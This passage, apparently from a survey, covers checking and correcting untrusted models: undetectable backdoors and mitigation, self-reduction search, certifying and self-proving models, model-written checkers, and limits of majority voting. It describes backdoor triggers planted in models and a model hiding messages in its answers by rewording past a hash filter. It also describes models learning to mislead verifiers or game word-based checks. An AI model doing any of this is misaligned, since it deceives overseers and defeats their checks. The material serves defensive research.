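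One of Rubinfeld and Vasilyan's tester-learner pairs learns halfspaces, which are functions that compare a weighted sum of the measurements with a threshold. The learner works because low-degree polynomials approximate halfspaces well when inputs are Gaussian. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan proved that this remains true whenever the averages of products of a few measurements are close to their Gaussian values, so the tester only has to check these averages. With 100 measurements, there are 5,050 products of two and 171,700 products of three, including those that repeat a measurement. For a fixed accuracy, testing and learning together take time polynomial in the number of measurements, as learning alone does.

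For other functions, testing takes far more computation than learning. A function on n-bit strings is monotone if changing a 0 to a 1 never changes the answer from "yes" to "no". Learning monotone functions from uniformly random examples takes roughly 2^√n steps, but any tester and learner together need a number of steps exponential in n. For n = 10,000, adding the test raises the exponent from about 100 to about 10,000, ignoring smaller factors. There is a similar gap for convex sets with Gaussian inputs. So no general method can add a fast test to every learner, and each mitigator would probably need a test designed for it.

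Goldwasser and colleagues also suggest proving that if a mitigator's new model is accurate, the data must have had enough structure. The user could then check the assumption by measuring the new model's accuracy. Without such a theorem, high accuracy is not evidence of security, because a backdoored model is accurate too.

### When is detection hopeless?

Mitigation is most valuable when nobody can detect the problem. The proofs that backdoors can be undetectable are about finding them in the model itself. A user could instead try to detect bad inputs as they arrive, but this can also be impossible, even if the user trained the model honestly.

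*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) gives an example based on public-key encryption. Each ordinary input contains a public key, a bit, and an encrypted copy of the same bit, and the correct label is the decrypted value of that copy. A model can learn this task easily by reading the unencrypted bit. If an attacker sends inputs in which the two bits are independent, any efficient model will be wrong about half the time, and the user can't recognise these inputs without breaking the encryption.

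They also prove that in classification, where each input has one right label, every task that is easy enough to learn has either an attack or a defence that beats all sufficiently weaker opponents. The winning side can use circuits of size S, while its opponents are limited to circuits much smaller than √S. But the guarantees are weak. With one choice of constants, the attack causes errors on at least 10% of its inputs. The defence either keeps the error rate on the attacker's inputs below 25% or flags them at a rate that differs from normal by at least 0.00005. Detecting so small a difference could take hundreds of millions of inputs.

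The defence treats a disagreement between two models as a sign of error, because two different labels can't both be right. This no longer works when a question has many valid answers. Gluch and colleagues construct such a task in which neither side wins in this sense, although the advantage is slightly less than quadratic. A defender who does extra computation after seeing the input can still succeed, even though no fixed model of limited size can.

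These results are compatible with the ones on mitigation. Gluch and colleagues point out that their defender trains the model, while a mitigator has to work with one that an attacker may have built. The mitigators also rely on structure in the true labels that the encryption example lacks.

The proofs of undetectable backdoors also assume the attacker has a lot of control over the model. If the attacker could affect training only through the labels of poisoned data, a defender with enough labelled examples can learn the trigger condition. Kaneko adds that a secret key doesn't help such an attacker, because either the key is part of the input, where the defender can read it, or the model has to learn the key's effects from the labels.

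Kaneko tested this with two triggers that depended on a secret key. When the key was a single position in the text, the attack and the defender's reconstruction improved together. When the key made the trigger as hard to learn as a standard cryptographic problem, neither the reconstruction nor the attack did better than chance.

This result is about reconstructing the trigger condition from examples, not detecting that a model has a backdoor. It also does not cover attackers who edit the weights, control the randomness used in training, or design the training inputs around a secret. A company that trains its own model on text from the internet may face only the weaker attackers that the result covers, though someone could also plant inputs designed around a secret in that text. A user who downloads a finished model can't rule out any of these attacks, so the proofs that detection can be impossible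 still apply.

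## Can software discover the identities that self-correction needs?

Every self-corrector described so far relies on an identity that a person worked out by hand. *Learning Randomized Reductions* (Erata, Paradise and colleagues, 2026) presents Bitween, a tool that automates the search and found identities for 64 of 80 test functions. Most of these functions are short formulas on the real numbers, where an identity alone doesn't give the guarantee that the classical correctors have.

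### Learning an identity instead of a function

To find a random self-reduction, Bitween has to learn the query functions and a formula from examples of f's values. The query functions give the points where the user will call P, such as x + r and r, and the formula combines P's outputs into f(x).

Independent random inputs would almost never include x, r and x + r together, so they would rarely show how the values at such points are related. Erata and colleagues therefore give the learner groups of correlated samples, such as x, r and x + r, in which each input is uniformly random on its own. The learner has less freedom than if it could choose its own inputs.

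Learning an identity can be much easier than learning the function. Every linear function on n-bit strings satisfies f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r), so a learner that knows f is linear can output this identity without seeing any examples. Learning f itself takes at least n examples. A learner that can reconstruct f accurately can test every candidate identity on its copy, but this search may take exponential time.

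### How Bitween searches

The basic version of Bitween receives a program P, a list of query functions and a maximum degree. It works as follows:

1. Draw random values of x and r, and call P at every query point. The standard queries are x + r, x − r, x·r, x and r.
2. Form all products of the outputs up to the maximum degree, such as P(x)P(r). These products are called monomials.
3. Pick one output as the target, and use linear regression to write it as a weighted sum of monomials. Do the same with each of the other outputs as the target.
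4. Drop the monomials whose weights are close to zero and fit the rest again, until no more drop out.
5. Round each weight to a nearby fraction with a small denominator.
6. Test the resulting identity on samples that the regression didn't use, then try to verify it with algebra software.

For example, if P squares its input and the target is P(x + r), the search can find the identity P(x + r) = 2P(x) + 2P(r) − P(x − r). For x = 3 and r = 1, the right side is 18 + 2 − 4 = 16, which is 4².

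Dropping monomials matters because there can be more of them than samples. Five outputs give 56 monomials of degree at most 3, counting the constant, while the experiments used 30 samples per function. With a weight for each monomial, ordinary regression can usually fit the 30 samples in infinitely many ways, and most of these fits fail on new inputs. Bitween also runs lasso, a form of regression that favours solutions where most weights are zero. This works when the true identity has only a few terms.

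For the final check, Bitween substitutes the formula for f into the identity, moves everything to one side of the equation and uses SymPy, an open-source algebra program, to simplify it. If that side simplifies to 0, the identity holds for f itself, even if P made errors during the search. Without a formula for f, the user can only test the identity on P's outputs, and a program that computes the wrong function may satisfy an identity that f doesn't.

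### The sigmoid identity

The sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any real number into a number between 0 and 1, and neural networks often use it. From 15 random pairs of x and r, Bitween found this identity:

σ(x) = σ(x + r)(σ(r) − 1) / (2σ(x + r)σ(r) − σ(x + r) − σ(r))

Erata and colleagues know of no earlier random self-reduction for the sigmoid. To check it for x = 0.5 and r = 1, we need σ(1.5) = 0.81757 and σ(1) = 0.73106:

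| Part | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Numerator | 0.81757 × (0.73106 − 1) | −0.21988 |
| Denominator | 2 × 0.81757 × 0.73106 − 0.81757 − 0.73106 | −0.35324 |
| Quotient | −0.21988 / −0.35324 | 0.6225 |

Computing σ(0.5) directly also gives 0.6225.

The identity is a familiar rule in another form. For every x, σ(x)/(1 − σ(x)) equals e^x, and e^x = e^(x + r)/e^r. Writing this rule in terms of σ gives Bitween's formula. Although the formula is a fraction, regression can find it, because multiplying it out gives a sum of four monomials:

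σ(x + r) = σ(x)σ(x + r) + σ(x)σ(r) + σ(x + r)σ(r) − 2σ(x)σ(x + r)σ(r)

### Results on 80 functions

The benchmark has 80 functions, including arithmetic, exponential, logarithmic and trigonometric functions, and activation and loss functions from machine learning. With the standard queries and linear regression, Bitween found at least one identity for 43 of them (54%). Erata and colleagues also tried replacing linear regression with three other search methods, which solved between 32% and 51% of the functions.

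A second version adds a language model that can propose its own query functions and use Bitween's regression and verification as tools. For f(x) = e^(x²), linear regression with the standard queries found nothing, but the language model found f(x)f(y) = f(√(x² + y²)). When SymPy can't reduce a proposed identity to 0, it returns the remainder, which the model can often subtract to get a true identity.

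With Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025, this version solved 64 functions:

| Method | Functions solved | Identities verified | Identities not verified | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, standard queries | 54% | 87 | 46 | 5 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4.1 alone | 64% | 539 | 172 | 286 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4.1 with Bitween's tools | 80% | 1,628 | 26 | 378 seconds |

The tools reduced the share of unverified identities from 24% to 1.6%. They helped weaker models less. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, solved 62% of the functions without the tools and 59% with them.

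An unverified identity may still be true. Eleven of the 26 in the last row are for the base-2 logarithm, for which SymPy verified none of the model's proposals, though it verified all 40 for the natural logarithm. Both functions satisfy f(xy) = f(x) + f(y), so SymPy probably failed to simplify some true identities.

The number of solved functions may also be too high because some trivial identities remain. Erata and colleagues removed trivial and redundant identities by hand, leaving 793 of the 1,628, but they acknowledge that they may have missed some. One remaining identity for the secant, which is 1/cos x, is f(x + r)cos(x + r) = 1. This only restates the definition, and a user who can compute the cosine doesn't need a program for the secant.

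Other identities are true and informative but don't randomize every call. For the remainder modulo R, the language model found f(x + y) = f(f(x) + f(y)). Suppose R = 100 and the user splits an input that ends in 46 into two random parts. The two remainders add up to 46 or 146, so the outer call always receives one of these two numbers. If P is wrong on both, the corrector fails no matter how often it repeats the procedure. The classical corrector avoids the outer call by subtracting 100 itself when the sum is 100 or more.

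Claude Opus 4.1 with the tools found no usable identity for GELU or Swish, two activation functions common in language models. But this doesn't prove that none exists. The same system also found none for ln(1 + x), which satisfies f(x + y + xy) = f(x) + f(y), although it had used the query x + y + xy successfully for 1/(1 + x).

Bitween also handles functions of matrices, vectors and other algebraic objects. On 17 such functions, linear regression solved 11, while Claude Opus 4.1 solved all 17 both with and without the tools.

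### From an identity to a corrector

In modular arithmetic, adding a uniformly random r to x gives each call's input the same distribution whatever x is. The real line has no uniform distribution, so the user has to draw r from a limited range, and the distribution of x + r changes with x.

The sigmoid program that Erata and colleagues use as an example shows the problem. It approximates e^(−x) by the first 30 terms of an infinite series. Between −10 and 10, its output is within 0.003 of the true sigmoid, but the error grows quickly above that range. Suppose a user wants σ(9) and draws r uniformly between −10 and 10. In 40% of rounds, 9 + r is above 11, where the program is off by more than 0.05. At 19, it returns almost 0 instead of almost 1. So the corrector can get very bad outputs from a program that is accurate on the whole range the user cares about.

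Periodic functions such as the cosine avoid this problem, because angles wrap around a circle, which does have a uniform distribution. The mitigators for convex sets also avoid it, but they work only for linear functions and polynomials.

Division can also magnify P's errors. Suppose the user wants σ(0.5) and draws r = 8. Both σ(8.5) and σ(8) are very close to 1, so the numerator and denominator of the identity are both close to 0. If P's value for σ(8.5) is too high by 0.0001, the result is 0.764 instead of 0.622, an error about 1,400 times as large. With r = 1, the same error in σ(1.5) changes the result by less than 0.0002.

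Keeping r small would limit this magnification, but the calls would then all be close to x. With r between −1 and 1, a program that is wrong everywhere between −0.5 and 1.5 gives wrong values in every round for x = 0.5, although it is wrong on only a tenth of the range from −10 to 10. A corrector for the sigmoid therefore needs its own analysis of how widely r should vary and how accurate P must be. Erata and colleagues measured how many identities Bitween finds but did not measure how well those identities repair faulty programs.

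The benchmark is also far from the tasks people use untrusted models for. A user who doubts a sigmoid program can compute the formula directly. For a task such as recognizing a tumour in a scan, nobody has a formula that SymPy could check, and there may be no short algebraic relation to find. Even a network built from sigmoids doesn't generally satisfy the sigmoid's identity, because adding two sigmoids breaks it.

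### Protecting cryptographic chips

Modular arithmetic avoids both problems of the real line, because random numbers can be uniform and answers are exact. In *Systematic Use of Random Self-Reducibility in Cryptographic Code against Physical Attacks*, Erata, Chiu and colleagues (2024) used known identities from this area to protect chips against attackers with physical access. Such an attacker can measure a chip's power consumption, which depends on the data it is processing, or briefly disturb its voltage to cause an error.

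A single error can let an attacker steal a key. Many programs speed up RSA signatures by calculating separately modulo two secret primes, p and q, and combining the results. Suppose a voltage glitch spoils only the calculation modulo p. The difference between the faulty signature and the correct one is then a multiple of q but not of p, so the attacker can find q by computing the greatest common divisor of this difference and the public number pq.

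The main secret calculation in RSA is a^x mod R, where x is secret. The defence splits x into two random numbers, x1 and x2, that add up to x modulo a number that depends on R, and multiplies a^x1 by a^x2 mod R. It does this ten times with fresh random numbers and returns the most common result. Repeating the calculation with the same x would also correct occasional faults, but it would give the attacker repeated measurements of the same secret values. Random splitting makes the power consumption depend mostly on the random numbers.

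Erata and colleagues tested six operations on a common type of microcontroller, with 1,280 attempted glitches for each. Protection reduced the number of wrong outputs the glitches caused from between 63 and 196 per operation to between 1 and 14, an average reduction of 95.4%. For RSA signatures the number fell from 168 to 7. The remaining 7 are still a risk because one faulty signature may reveal the key.

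They also measured power leakage for four operations, using a statistical test that compares the chip's power consumption on two kinds of input. Values above about 4.5 or 5 normally count as evidence of a leak. The defence reduced the peak values from between 277 and 472 to between 4.1 and 7.8, but only one of the four operations ended up below the threshold.

This method requires many more calls to the original routine. Ten rounds take 20 calls for an exponentiation and 40 for a multiplication, which requires splitting both inputs. The calls can run in parallel on suitable hardware. A longer version of the paper, *Systematic Use of Random Self-Reducibility against Physical Attacks* (2024), lists identities for eleven operations, including matrix multiplication and the number theoretic transform, which newer encryption methods use to multiply polynomials. The method can't protect an operation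 that has no such identity.

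## Can a model supply its own proof or its own checker?

A checker in Blum's sense can use only the ordinary answers of the program P. If P also outputs a certificate with each answer, users can check more functions. Researchers have trained a small model to produce certificates for the greatest common divisor. Others have had language models write checkers, but nobody has proved that those checkers reject every wrong answer.

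### Certifying the greatest common divisor

A certifying algorithm outputs a certificate with every answer. A simple example is one that computes the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two numbers, which is the largest number that divides both. Paradise (2026) uses 92 and 78, whose GCD is 2, in the MIT lecture *Self-Proving Models*.

A user can easily see that 2 divides both 92 and 78, but this doesn't rule out a larger common divisor. The certificate rules it out with two integers called Bézout coefficients, here −11 and 13. The user confirms that −11·92 + 13·78 = −1,012 + 1,014 = 2. Any number that divides both 92 and 78 also divides this sum, so it can't be larger than 2.

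The user has to check both that the returned number divides 92 and 78 and that the weighted sum equals that number. A program that returned 1 would pass the division test, but it couldn't supply coefficients that give 1, because every sum of multiples of 92 and 78 is even. A program that returned 4 could supply the coefficients −22 and 26, but 4 doesn't divide 78.

Euclid's algorithm finds the coefficients while it computes the GCD. It divides the larger number by the smaller one, then repeatedly divides the previous divisor by the remainder. The extended version also writes each remainder in terms of the original numbers:

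| Remainder | How it arises | In terms of 92 and 78 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 92 − 1·78 | 1·92 − 1·78 |
| 8 | 78 − 5·14 | −5·92 + 6·78 |
| 6 | 14 − 1·8 | 6·92 − 7·78 |
| 2 | 8 − 1·6 | −11·92 + 13·78 |

The next remainder is 0, so the algorithm stops and returns 2 with the coefficients in the last row.

The check always takes two multiplications, an addition and two divisions, while Euclid's algorithm takes up to 18 divisions for numbers up to 10,000, and more for larger ones. The check uses no random numbers, so a wrong answer never passes. Like Freivalds' check, it makes no further calls to P.

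Certificates also help with satisfiability, where nobody knows how to check a "no" using only a program's yes-or-no answers. Many satisfiability solvers can output a proof with each "no", in the form of a list of logical steps ending in a contradiction. A simple program can check each step, but the proof can be far longer than the formula.

### What is a self-proving model?

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) extended this idea to trained models in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*. The paper appeared at a machine learning conference in 2025 as *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs*.

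Their definition starts with an interactive proof for the target function f. Its verifier V, which a person writes, receives an input x and a proposed answer y, and must satisfy two conditions:

- **Completeness:** there is an honest prover that, for every x, always gets V to accept f(x).
- **Soundness:** for every x, every wrong answer y and every prover, V accepts with probability at most s.

The model P answers an input x drawn from a given distribution D, and also acts as the prover by sending the verifier V messages to support its answer. P is β-self-proving if V accepts with probability at least β.

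Soundness holds for every input and every prover, even one with unlimited computing power, access to V's code and a full record of the conversation. The model's rate of success in proving its answers, β, is only an average over D, so a model with β = 0.96 might fail on the same 4% of inputs every time. An attacker who planted a backdoor could stop the model from proving its answers on chosen inputs, but V would still accept a wrong answer on any of them with probability at most s.

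A self-proving model is right on at least a share β − s of inputs, because V accepts its answers on at least a share β of inputs and accepts wrong answers on at most a share s. V may also reject a right answer because P failed to prove it. After a rejection, the user can call P again, if its outputs vary, or try another model.

Unlike the mitigators for backdoored models, this approach doesn't need uniform inputs or a random self-reduction, so D can be whatever users send. The definition also covers more functions than Blum's, because a self-proving model can learn any strategy that convinces V, while the honest prover in Blum and Kannan's proofs can use only values of f. Every problem in PSPACE has a suitable verifier, including satisfiability, where the model could act as the prover in the sum-check protocol. But the existence of an honest prover doesn't mean that a model of practical size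 can learn to imitate it.

### Two training methods

Amit and colleagues call their first method transcript learning. The developer runs an honest prover with the verifier V on many inputs and saves transcripts of the conversations that V accepts. The model then learns to predict the prover's part of each transcript, one token at a time, starting with the answer.

This method maximizes the probability that the model reproduces the recorded transcript. That is a lower bound on the probability that V accepts, because an answer may have several valid proofs. For 92 and 78, the coefficients −11 and 13 give 2, and so do 28 and −33. If the transcript contains the first pair, a model that outputs the second has proved its answer but gets no credit.

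Under certain conditions, transcript learning provably produces a model that fails to prove at most a fraction ε of its answers on average. The bound on the number of transcripts needed is proportional to (C/ε)², where C is the maximum number of tokens the prover sends, so halving the maximum proof length reduces the bound to a quarter. One condition is that the training objective is concave, meaning roughly that it has a single peak, which isn't true of neural networks in general.

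The developer also needs a source of transcripts. If proofs are hard to find, the developer may be able to start with a proof and construct the input from it. For example, some cryptographic systems need a prime p together with the prime factors of p − 1. Factoring a large p − 1 is hard, but the developer can multiply chosen primes together, add 1, and test whether the result is prime. However, inputs made this way may differ from the ones users send.

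The second method, reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, doesn't need an honest prover. The model generates its own answers and proofs, and the developer runs V on them. Training then makes the accepted transcripts more likely, which directly increases the share of answers the model can prove. The model must already succeed sometimes, because it learns nothing from rejected transcripts. Transcript learning can provide this initial ability.

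Amit and colleagues regard reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, now a widely used way to train language models, as an implementation of their second method. But Paradise, a co-author, points out that the verifiers in such training have rarely been provably sound. Reinforcement learning favours any output that V accepts, so if V accepts some wrong answers, training can make the model produce more of them.

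### Training a transformer to prove its answers

Amit and colleagues tested both methods on the GCD. They trained a 6.3-million-parameter transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. The inputs were pairs of numbers from 1 to 10,000, drawn so that numbers from 1 to 10 were about as common as numbers from 1,000 to 10,000. The training set had about 10 million examples according to the paper's appendix, but about 1 million according to the main text. Training ran for 100,000 batches of 1,024 examples.

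They then tested the models on 1,000 new pairs:

| Training | Right answers | Answers proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | None |
| Transcripts | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcripts, then reinforcement | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcripts with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The model in the last row learned to write out the first few steps of Euclid's algorithm before the coefficients. V ignores these steps and checks only the final coefficients. Out of 1,000 pairs, this model proved its answer for 960, gave a correct answer without a valid proof for 26, and gave a wrong answer for 14. The model trained only on answers was right more often, but its user cannot tell which answers are wrong.

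Training on intermediate steps was also much faster than reinforcement learning. Each run took about 75 minutes on a single graphics processor, while the reinforcement learning run took more than a month. The gain from reinforcement learning is also less certain, because the paper gives it as 40% to 79.3% in the text but 60.3% to 78.3% in the table.

For every T that Amit and colleagues tried, models trained with T steps of Euclid's algorithm proved more answers than the algorithm reaches within T steps. The models therefore didn't simply copy out the algorithm.

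The choice of number base also had a small effect. Most of the experiments used base 210, which is 2·3·5·7. In a comparison of 68 bases, models using bases with more prime factors could prove a few percentage points more of their answers.

The experiment shows that a network can learn to produce valid certificates, but any computer can do the task without a model. Each function also needed its own trained model. Paradise says it is an open goal to build a single model that receives a verifier as part of its input and proves its answers to that verifier.

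### Learning the verifier as well

For many tasks, nobody knows how to write a sound verifier. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) therefore trains the verifier together with the prover. It treats the two as players in a game where the verifier commits to a strategy and the prover then responds. If the verifier is scored by its worst result on any input, the game's approximate equilibria are exactly the valid proof systems.

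Such an equilibrium is hard to reach in practice. Training on examples normally reduces average error, so it may leave a few inputs on which the prover can always mislead the verifier.

In one experiment, verifiers with a prover's help learned to decide almost perfectly whether two graphs with about ten vertices each were isomorphic. Networks that were too small to solve the task alone benefited most from the help.

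The other experiment used Python programs, half of which contained a subtle bug that GPT-4o-mini had inserted. GPT-4o was the prover, and the weaker GPT-4o-mini had to decide whether each program met its specification. With the two best protocols, the verifier was around 11% more accurate than one trained alone. A later change in the training method made the lone verifier much more accurate but had little effect on the protocols' average accuracy, so some of the original advantage came from how the lone verifier was trained.

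The equivalence between equilibria and proof systems doesn't make any of these trained verifiers sound. Hammond and Adam-Day warn that their methods don't guarantee safety in their current form. They add that the training rewards the prover for misleading the verifier, which could produce models better at manipulating people.

### Checkers written from labelled answers

A developer can ask a language model to write a verifier as ordinary code instead of training one. *AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) starts with model outputs labelled right or wrong. A language model drafts several small sets of Python functions, and each function tests one property of an output. In each of 20 rounds of revision, one call to the language model diagnoses a set's mistakes from examples, and another writes up to three revised versions of the set.

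The final sets contain one to six functions. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka measured how well they predict the labels using F1, a score out of 100 that penalizes both accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones. The table gives the best result for each of four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Task | Author of the checks | First draft | After revision | On another model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
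| AIME | Competition mathematics | GPT-5.4 | 38.8 | 80.1 | 74.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | GPT-5.4 | 47.4 | 79.6 | 78.7 |
| ComplexFuncBench | Multi-step function calls | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.6 | 96.4 | 74.3 |
| IFBench | Following instructions | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.4 | 81.5 | 79.5 |

The scores after revision are too optimistic, because they come from the same labelled answers that guided the revisions. The last column is a better test because it uses a different model's answers, but the questions are the same, so it doesn't show how the checks perform on new ones. Some sets of checks transferred badly. GPT-5.4's checks for ComplexFuncBench scored 85.1 on the original answers and 49.7 on the other model's, no better than its first draft.

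The checks also helped GPT-4.1 when it could run them on a draft before answering. Its accuracy rose from 34.7% to 51.7% on IFBench, but by only 1.6 to 6.6 percentage points on the other three benchmarks. On AIME, the increase was four more correct answers out of 60.

The code shows why these scores are hard to interpret. The best set for AIME compares the final answer with a "reference answer". According to the published prompt, a language model fills in this value from the question and the answer under test. The comparison is exact, but the reference answer may be wrong. The set also rejects solutions that use the word "try" twelve or more times. The LiveCodeBench set checks for words such as "probably" and "maybe" in the submitted program. These words may be signs of a bad solution, but removing them wouldn't correct it. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suggest using such checks as rewards in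 training, but a model could then learn to avoid the words without getting more answers right.

### Checkers written from software tests

Software tests are another source of examples. *FlyCatcher* (Souza, Lou and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn tests into checkers that monitor a program while it runs.

One of the FlyCatcher paper's examples comes from ZooKeeper, a system that coordinates groups of computers. An existing test creates a node, adds a child to it, removes the child, and confirms that the list of children is empty. The test would still pass if a bug made the program always return an empty list. FlyCatcher's checker keeps its own record of the children, updates it after each addition or removal, and compares it with the program's list, so it catches the bug as soon as the program adds a child.

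Souza and colleagues tried this on 400 tests from four large Java systems. They counted a checker as correct if it raised no alarm when they ran the system's entire test suite:

| Method | Checkers produced | No false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| FlyCatcher with Claude Sonnet 4 | 334 | 300 |
| FlyCatcher with GPT-4o | 256 | 231 |
| T2C, an earlier method without a language model | Not reported | 88 |

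In tests with artificial bugs inserted into the systems, FlyCatcher's checkers detected 5.2 times as many bugs as T2C's did. A checker cost about $0.60 to produce, and the maximum slowdown from running one ranged from 2.7% to 40.3% across the systems.

FlyCatcher ran each checker on a smaller set of tests before accepting it, and asked the language model to fix any that raised an alarm. About one in ten of the checkers that Claude Sonnet 4 produced still failed on the full suite. If the software has a bug that affects a test in the smaller set, a correct checker will also raise an alarm, and FlyCatcher will ask the language model to change the checker instead of the software.

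### What examples can't guarantee

Examples rarely determine the rule behind them. Souza and colleagues describe a test that adds the number 1 to an empty list and confirms that the list's length is 1. A checker that expected the length to equal the last number added would pass this test, but it would raise a false alarm when someone added 5 to an empty list. More tests would rule out this mistake, but any finite set of examples fits more than one rule.

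Soundness limits how often a checker accepts any wrong answer, whatever its source. A developer can instead measure how often the checker accepts wrong answers in a labelled sample, but the result holds only for wrong answers from the same source. A new model, or one trained to satisfy the checker, may make different mistakes.

The danger is greater when one model writes both the program and the checker, because it can make the same mistake in both. For example, a model might write a program that counts the days between two dates but wrongly treats every year divisible by 4 as a leap year. If the checker uses the same rule, both will count 29 February 1900, which didn't exist, and the checker will accept the wrong total. Blum limited the checker's running time to prevent this, but a model-written checker may repeat the program's calculation.

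FlyCatcher reduces this risk by hiding the tested functions' code from the language model that writes the checker. Using a different model for the checker may also help, but different models often make the same mistakes, as Zhang and colleagues found with finance questions.

### When the classical theory applies to model-written code

If the user can specify f exactly and f has a known checker, it doesn't matter that a model wrote the program. A user who asks for a fast matrix multiplication routine can run Freivalds' check on every product. The checker's proof of correctness covers any program, including one written to deceive the user.

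As another example, suppose a model writes a program to sort a list of 1,000 numbers. The output must be in order, which takes 999 comparisons to confirm. It must also contain the same numbers as the input, since a program that returned 1,000 zeros would pass the first test. To check this, the user can pick a prime q of about 2^61, larger than any number in the list, and draw a random r below q. The user then multiplies r − a for every number a in the input, does the same for the output, and compares the two products modulo q. If the lists contain different numbers, the products are equal for at most 999 values of r, so the probability of missing the error is below one in 10^15.

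Code also fits the theory's assumptions better than a chatbot does, since many programs keep no memory between calls and make no random choices. Compiled code can complete the thousands of calls that a self-test needs in well under a second. The user should run the program separately from the checker, because malicious code might otherwise read the checker's random numbers in advance or change its verdict.

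A model can write the checker too, provided that someone proves the checker sound. A model could also write that proof if a proof checker such as Lean confirms it, as with VP ≠ VNP. The user would then only have to check that the formal statement describes the right function. Paradise lists Lean-based languages for sound verifiers among his current projects.

These guarantees cover only the function the checker was designed to check. If a model writes the code for an online shop that sorts products by price, the sorting checker will detect a list in the wrong order but not a customer being charged twice.

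## Does any of this work for language models on open-ended tasks?

The known self-testers and self-correctors don't work for most open-ended tasks. They need a target function f with one right answer for each input, a way to compute that answer from the values of f at random inputs, and a program whose answer to one call doesn't depend on earlier calls. A user can usually meet the third requirement by starting a new conversation for each call. Nobody knows how to meet the first two for legal advice or a business plan. People usually ask the model several times instead and take the most common answer, but this leaves many mistakes uncorrected.

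### Requests with several good answers

Suppose a user asks for a letter turning down a job offer. Thousands of letters would do, so there is no single f(x) to compare the output with. Two samples will almost always differ, but that isn't evidence that either is bad. A majority vote over many samples doesn't help, because each letter will probably appear only once.

The user could define a narrower function that has one right answer, such as whether the letter names the right company, but a checker for that function wouldn't detect a rude tone. People disagree about the answers to other questions, such as whether a punishment is fair. The user could define f as the verdict of a particular panel, but a corrector only works if the verdicts follow a known pattern.

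Paul Christiano, who helped devise the backdoor game described earlier, gives the example of a system that picks at random from 100 answers, 99 good and one bad. If copies of the system can't agree on one of the good answers, there may be no way to identify the bad one, and the risk of returning it stays at 1%.

Having many acceptable answers also gives a dishonest model more freedom. The UK AI Security Institute's *Computational Complexity Theory* is a research agenda for the Alignment Project, a fund that began in 2025. It describes how a model could pick, from several plausible answers, one that contains a hidden message or prepares a later attack. Accepting only answers with a certain hash, a short string of bits computed from the text, would limit the choice, but the model could reword its answer until the hash matched. For a 10-bit hash, this would take about 1,000 attempts on average.

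### Why asking again is not self-correction

Many questions have one right answer, such as whether a clause in a contract is valid under Colombian law. A random self-reduction would replace this question with several random ones, each drawn from a distribution that doesn't depend on the original. Each would be just as likely to be about contracts if the original had been about traffic fines, but their answers together would have to determine whether the clause is valid. Nobody knows how to do this for questions in ordinary language.

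Even an exactly defined problem may have no random self-reduction. Satisfiability, for example, probably has no nonadaptive one. *A Note on the Hardness of Problems from Cryptographic Group Actions* (2022) states a similar result for the hardest problems at every level of the polynomial hierarchy.

Repeated sampling is different because every call has the same input x. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that as the number of samples grows, the vote settles on the model's most common answer to that prompt, whether or not it is right. If there are only two possible answers, the vote is right with these probabilities:

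| Chance that one sample is right | 5 votes | 25 votes | 101 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68% | 85% | 98% |
| 40% | 32% | 15% | 2% |

More votes help in the first row and hurt in the second. A self-corrector's chance of success on x depends on P's error rate over all inputs, so it can be high even if P is always wrong on x.

### How far voting helps

Voting works well when a model's mistakes vary from sample to sample. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) reports that voting raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, by 17.9 percentage points in the original experiments. Stronger models have less room to improve. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) tested eight reasoning models on the American law school admission test and found that sampling several answers had no meaningful effect. GPT-5, for example, scored 98.8% on 1,037 questions with one answer each, which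 left only about 12 errors for a vote to correct.

With enough attempts, models often produce a right answer that then loses the vote. The first two rows below come from Bay and Yearick's analysis of published samples. The third comes from *Model Capability Dominates*, in which Nitarach (2026) tested an open-weight model on 50 olympiad-level problems.

| Problems | Model | One answer | Vote | At least one attempt right |
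|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama-3-8B | 77% | 87% | 100% of problems, in 10,000 attempts |
| MATH-500, competition problems | Llama-3.2-1B | 27% | 45% | 88%, in 256 attempts |
| Olympiad level | gpt-oss-120b | 69% | 79%, with 8 votes | 91%, in 20 attempts |

On MATH-500, the vote had nearly reached its final accuracy after about 64 samples. Further samples added little to the vote, but they would still help a user who had a checker that recognized right answers.

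Nitarach also gave the voters different strategies, such as trying small cases first or working backwards from the goal. Mixtures of strategies solved 38 to 40 of the 50 problems, compared with an average of 39.3 when every voter had the same prompt.

A model's samples can agree strongly on a wrong answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and found that when at least 80% of the samples agreed, the answer was wrong 48% of the time. Althoubi (2026) cautions in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* that these samples came from students' separate runs, with no record of the exact model version.

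Althoubi's own experiment compared the same Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off. With reasoning on, the 8-billion-parameter model made fewer mistakes on MATH-500, but two wrong answers to the same problem matched 51% of the time, up from 38%. The match rate rose in all ten comparisons across two model sizes and five benchmarks. This didn't make voting less useful overall, because reasoning also reduced the number of problems on which the model was usually wrong. On MATH-500, going from one sample to eight removed about a quarter of the errors with reasoning on or off.

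Althoubi also tested seven ways of giving more weight to samples with higher apparent confidence. Across 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark, none of the seven was reliably better than a simple vote.

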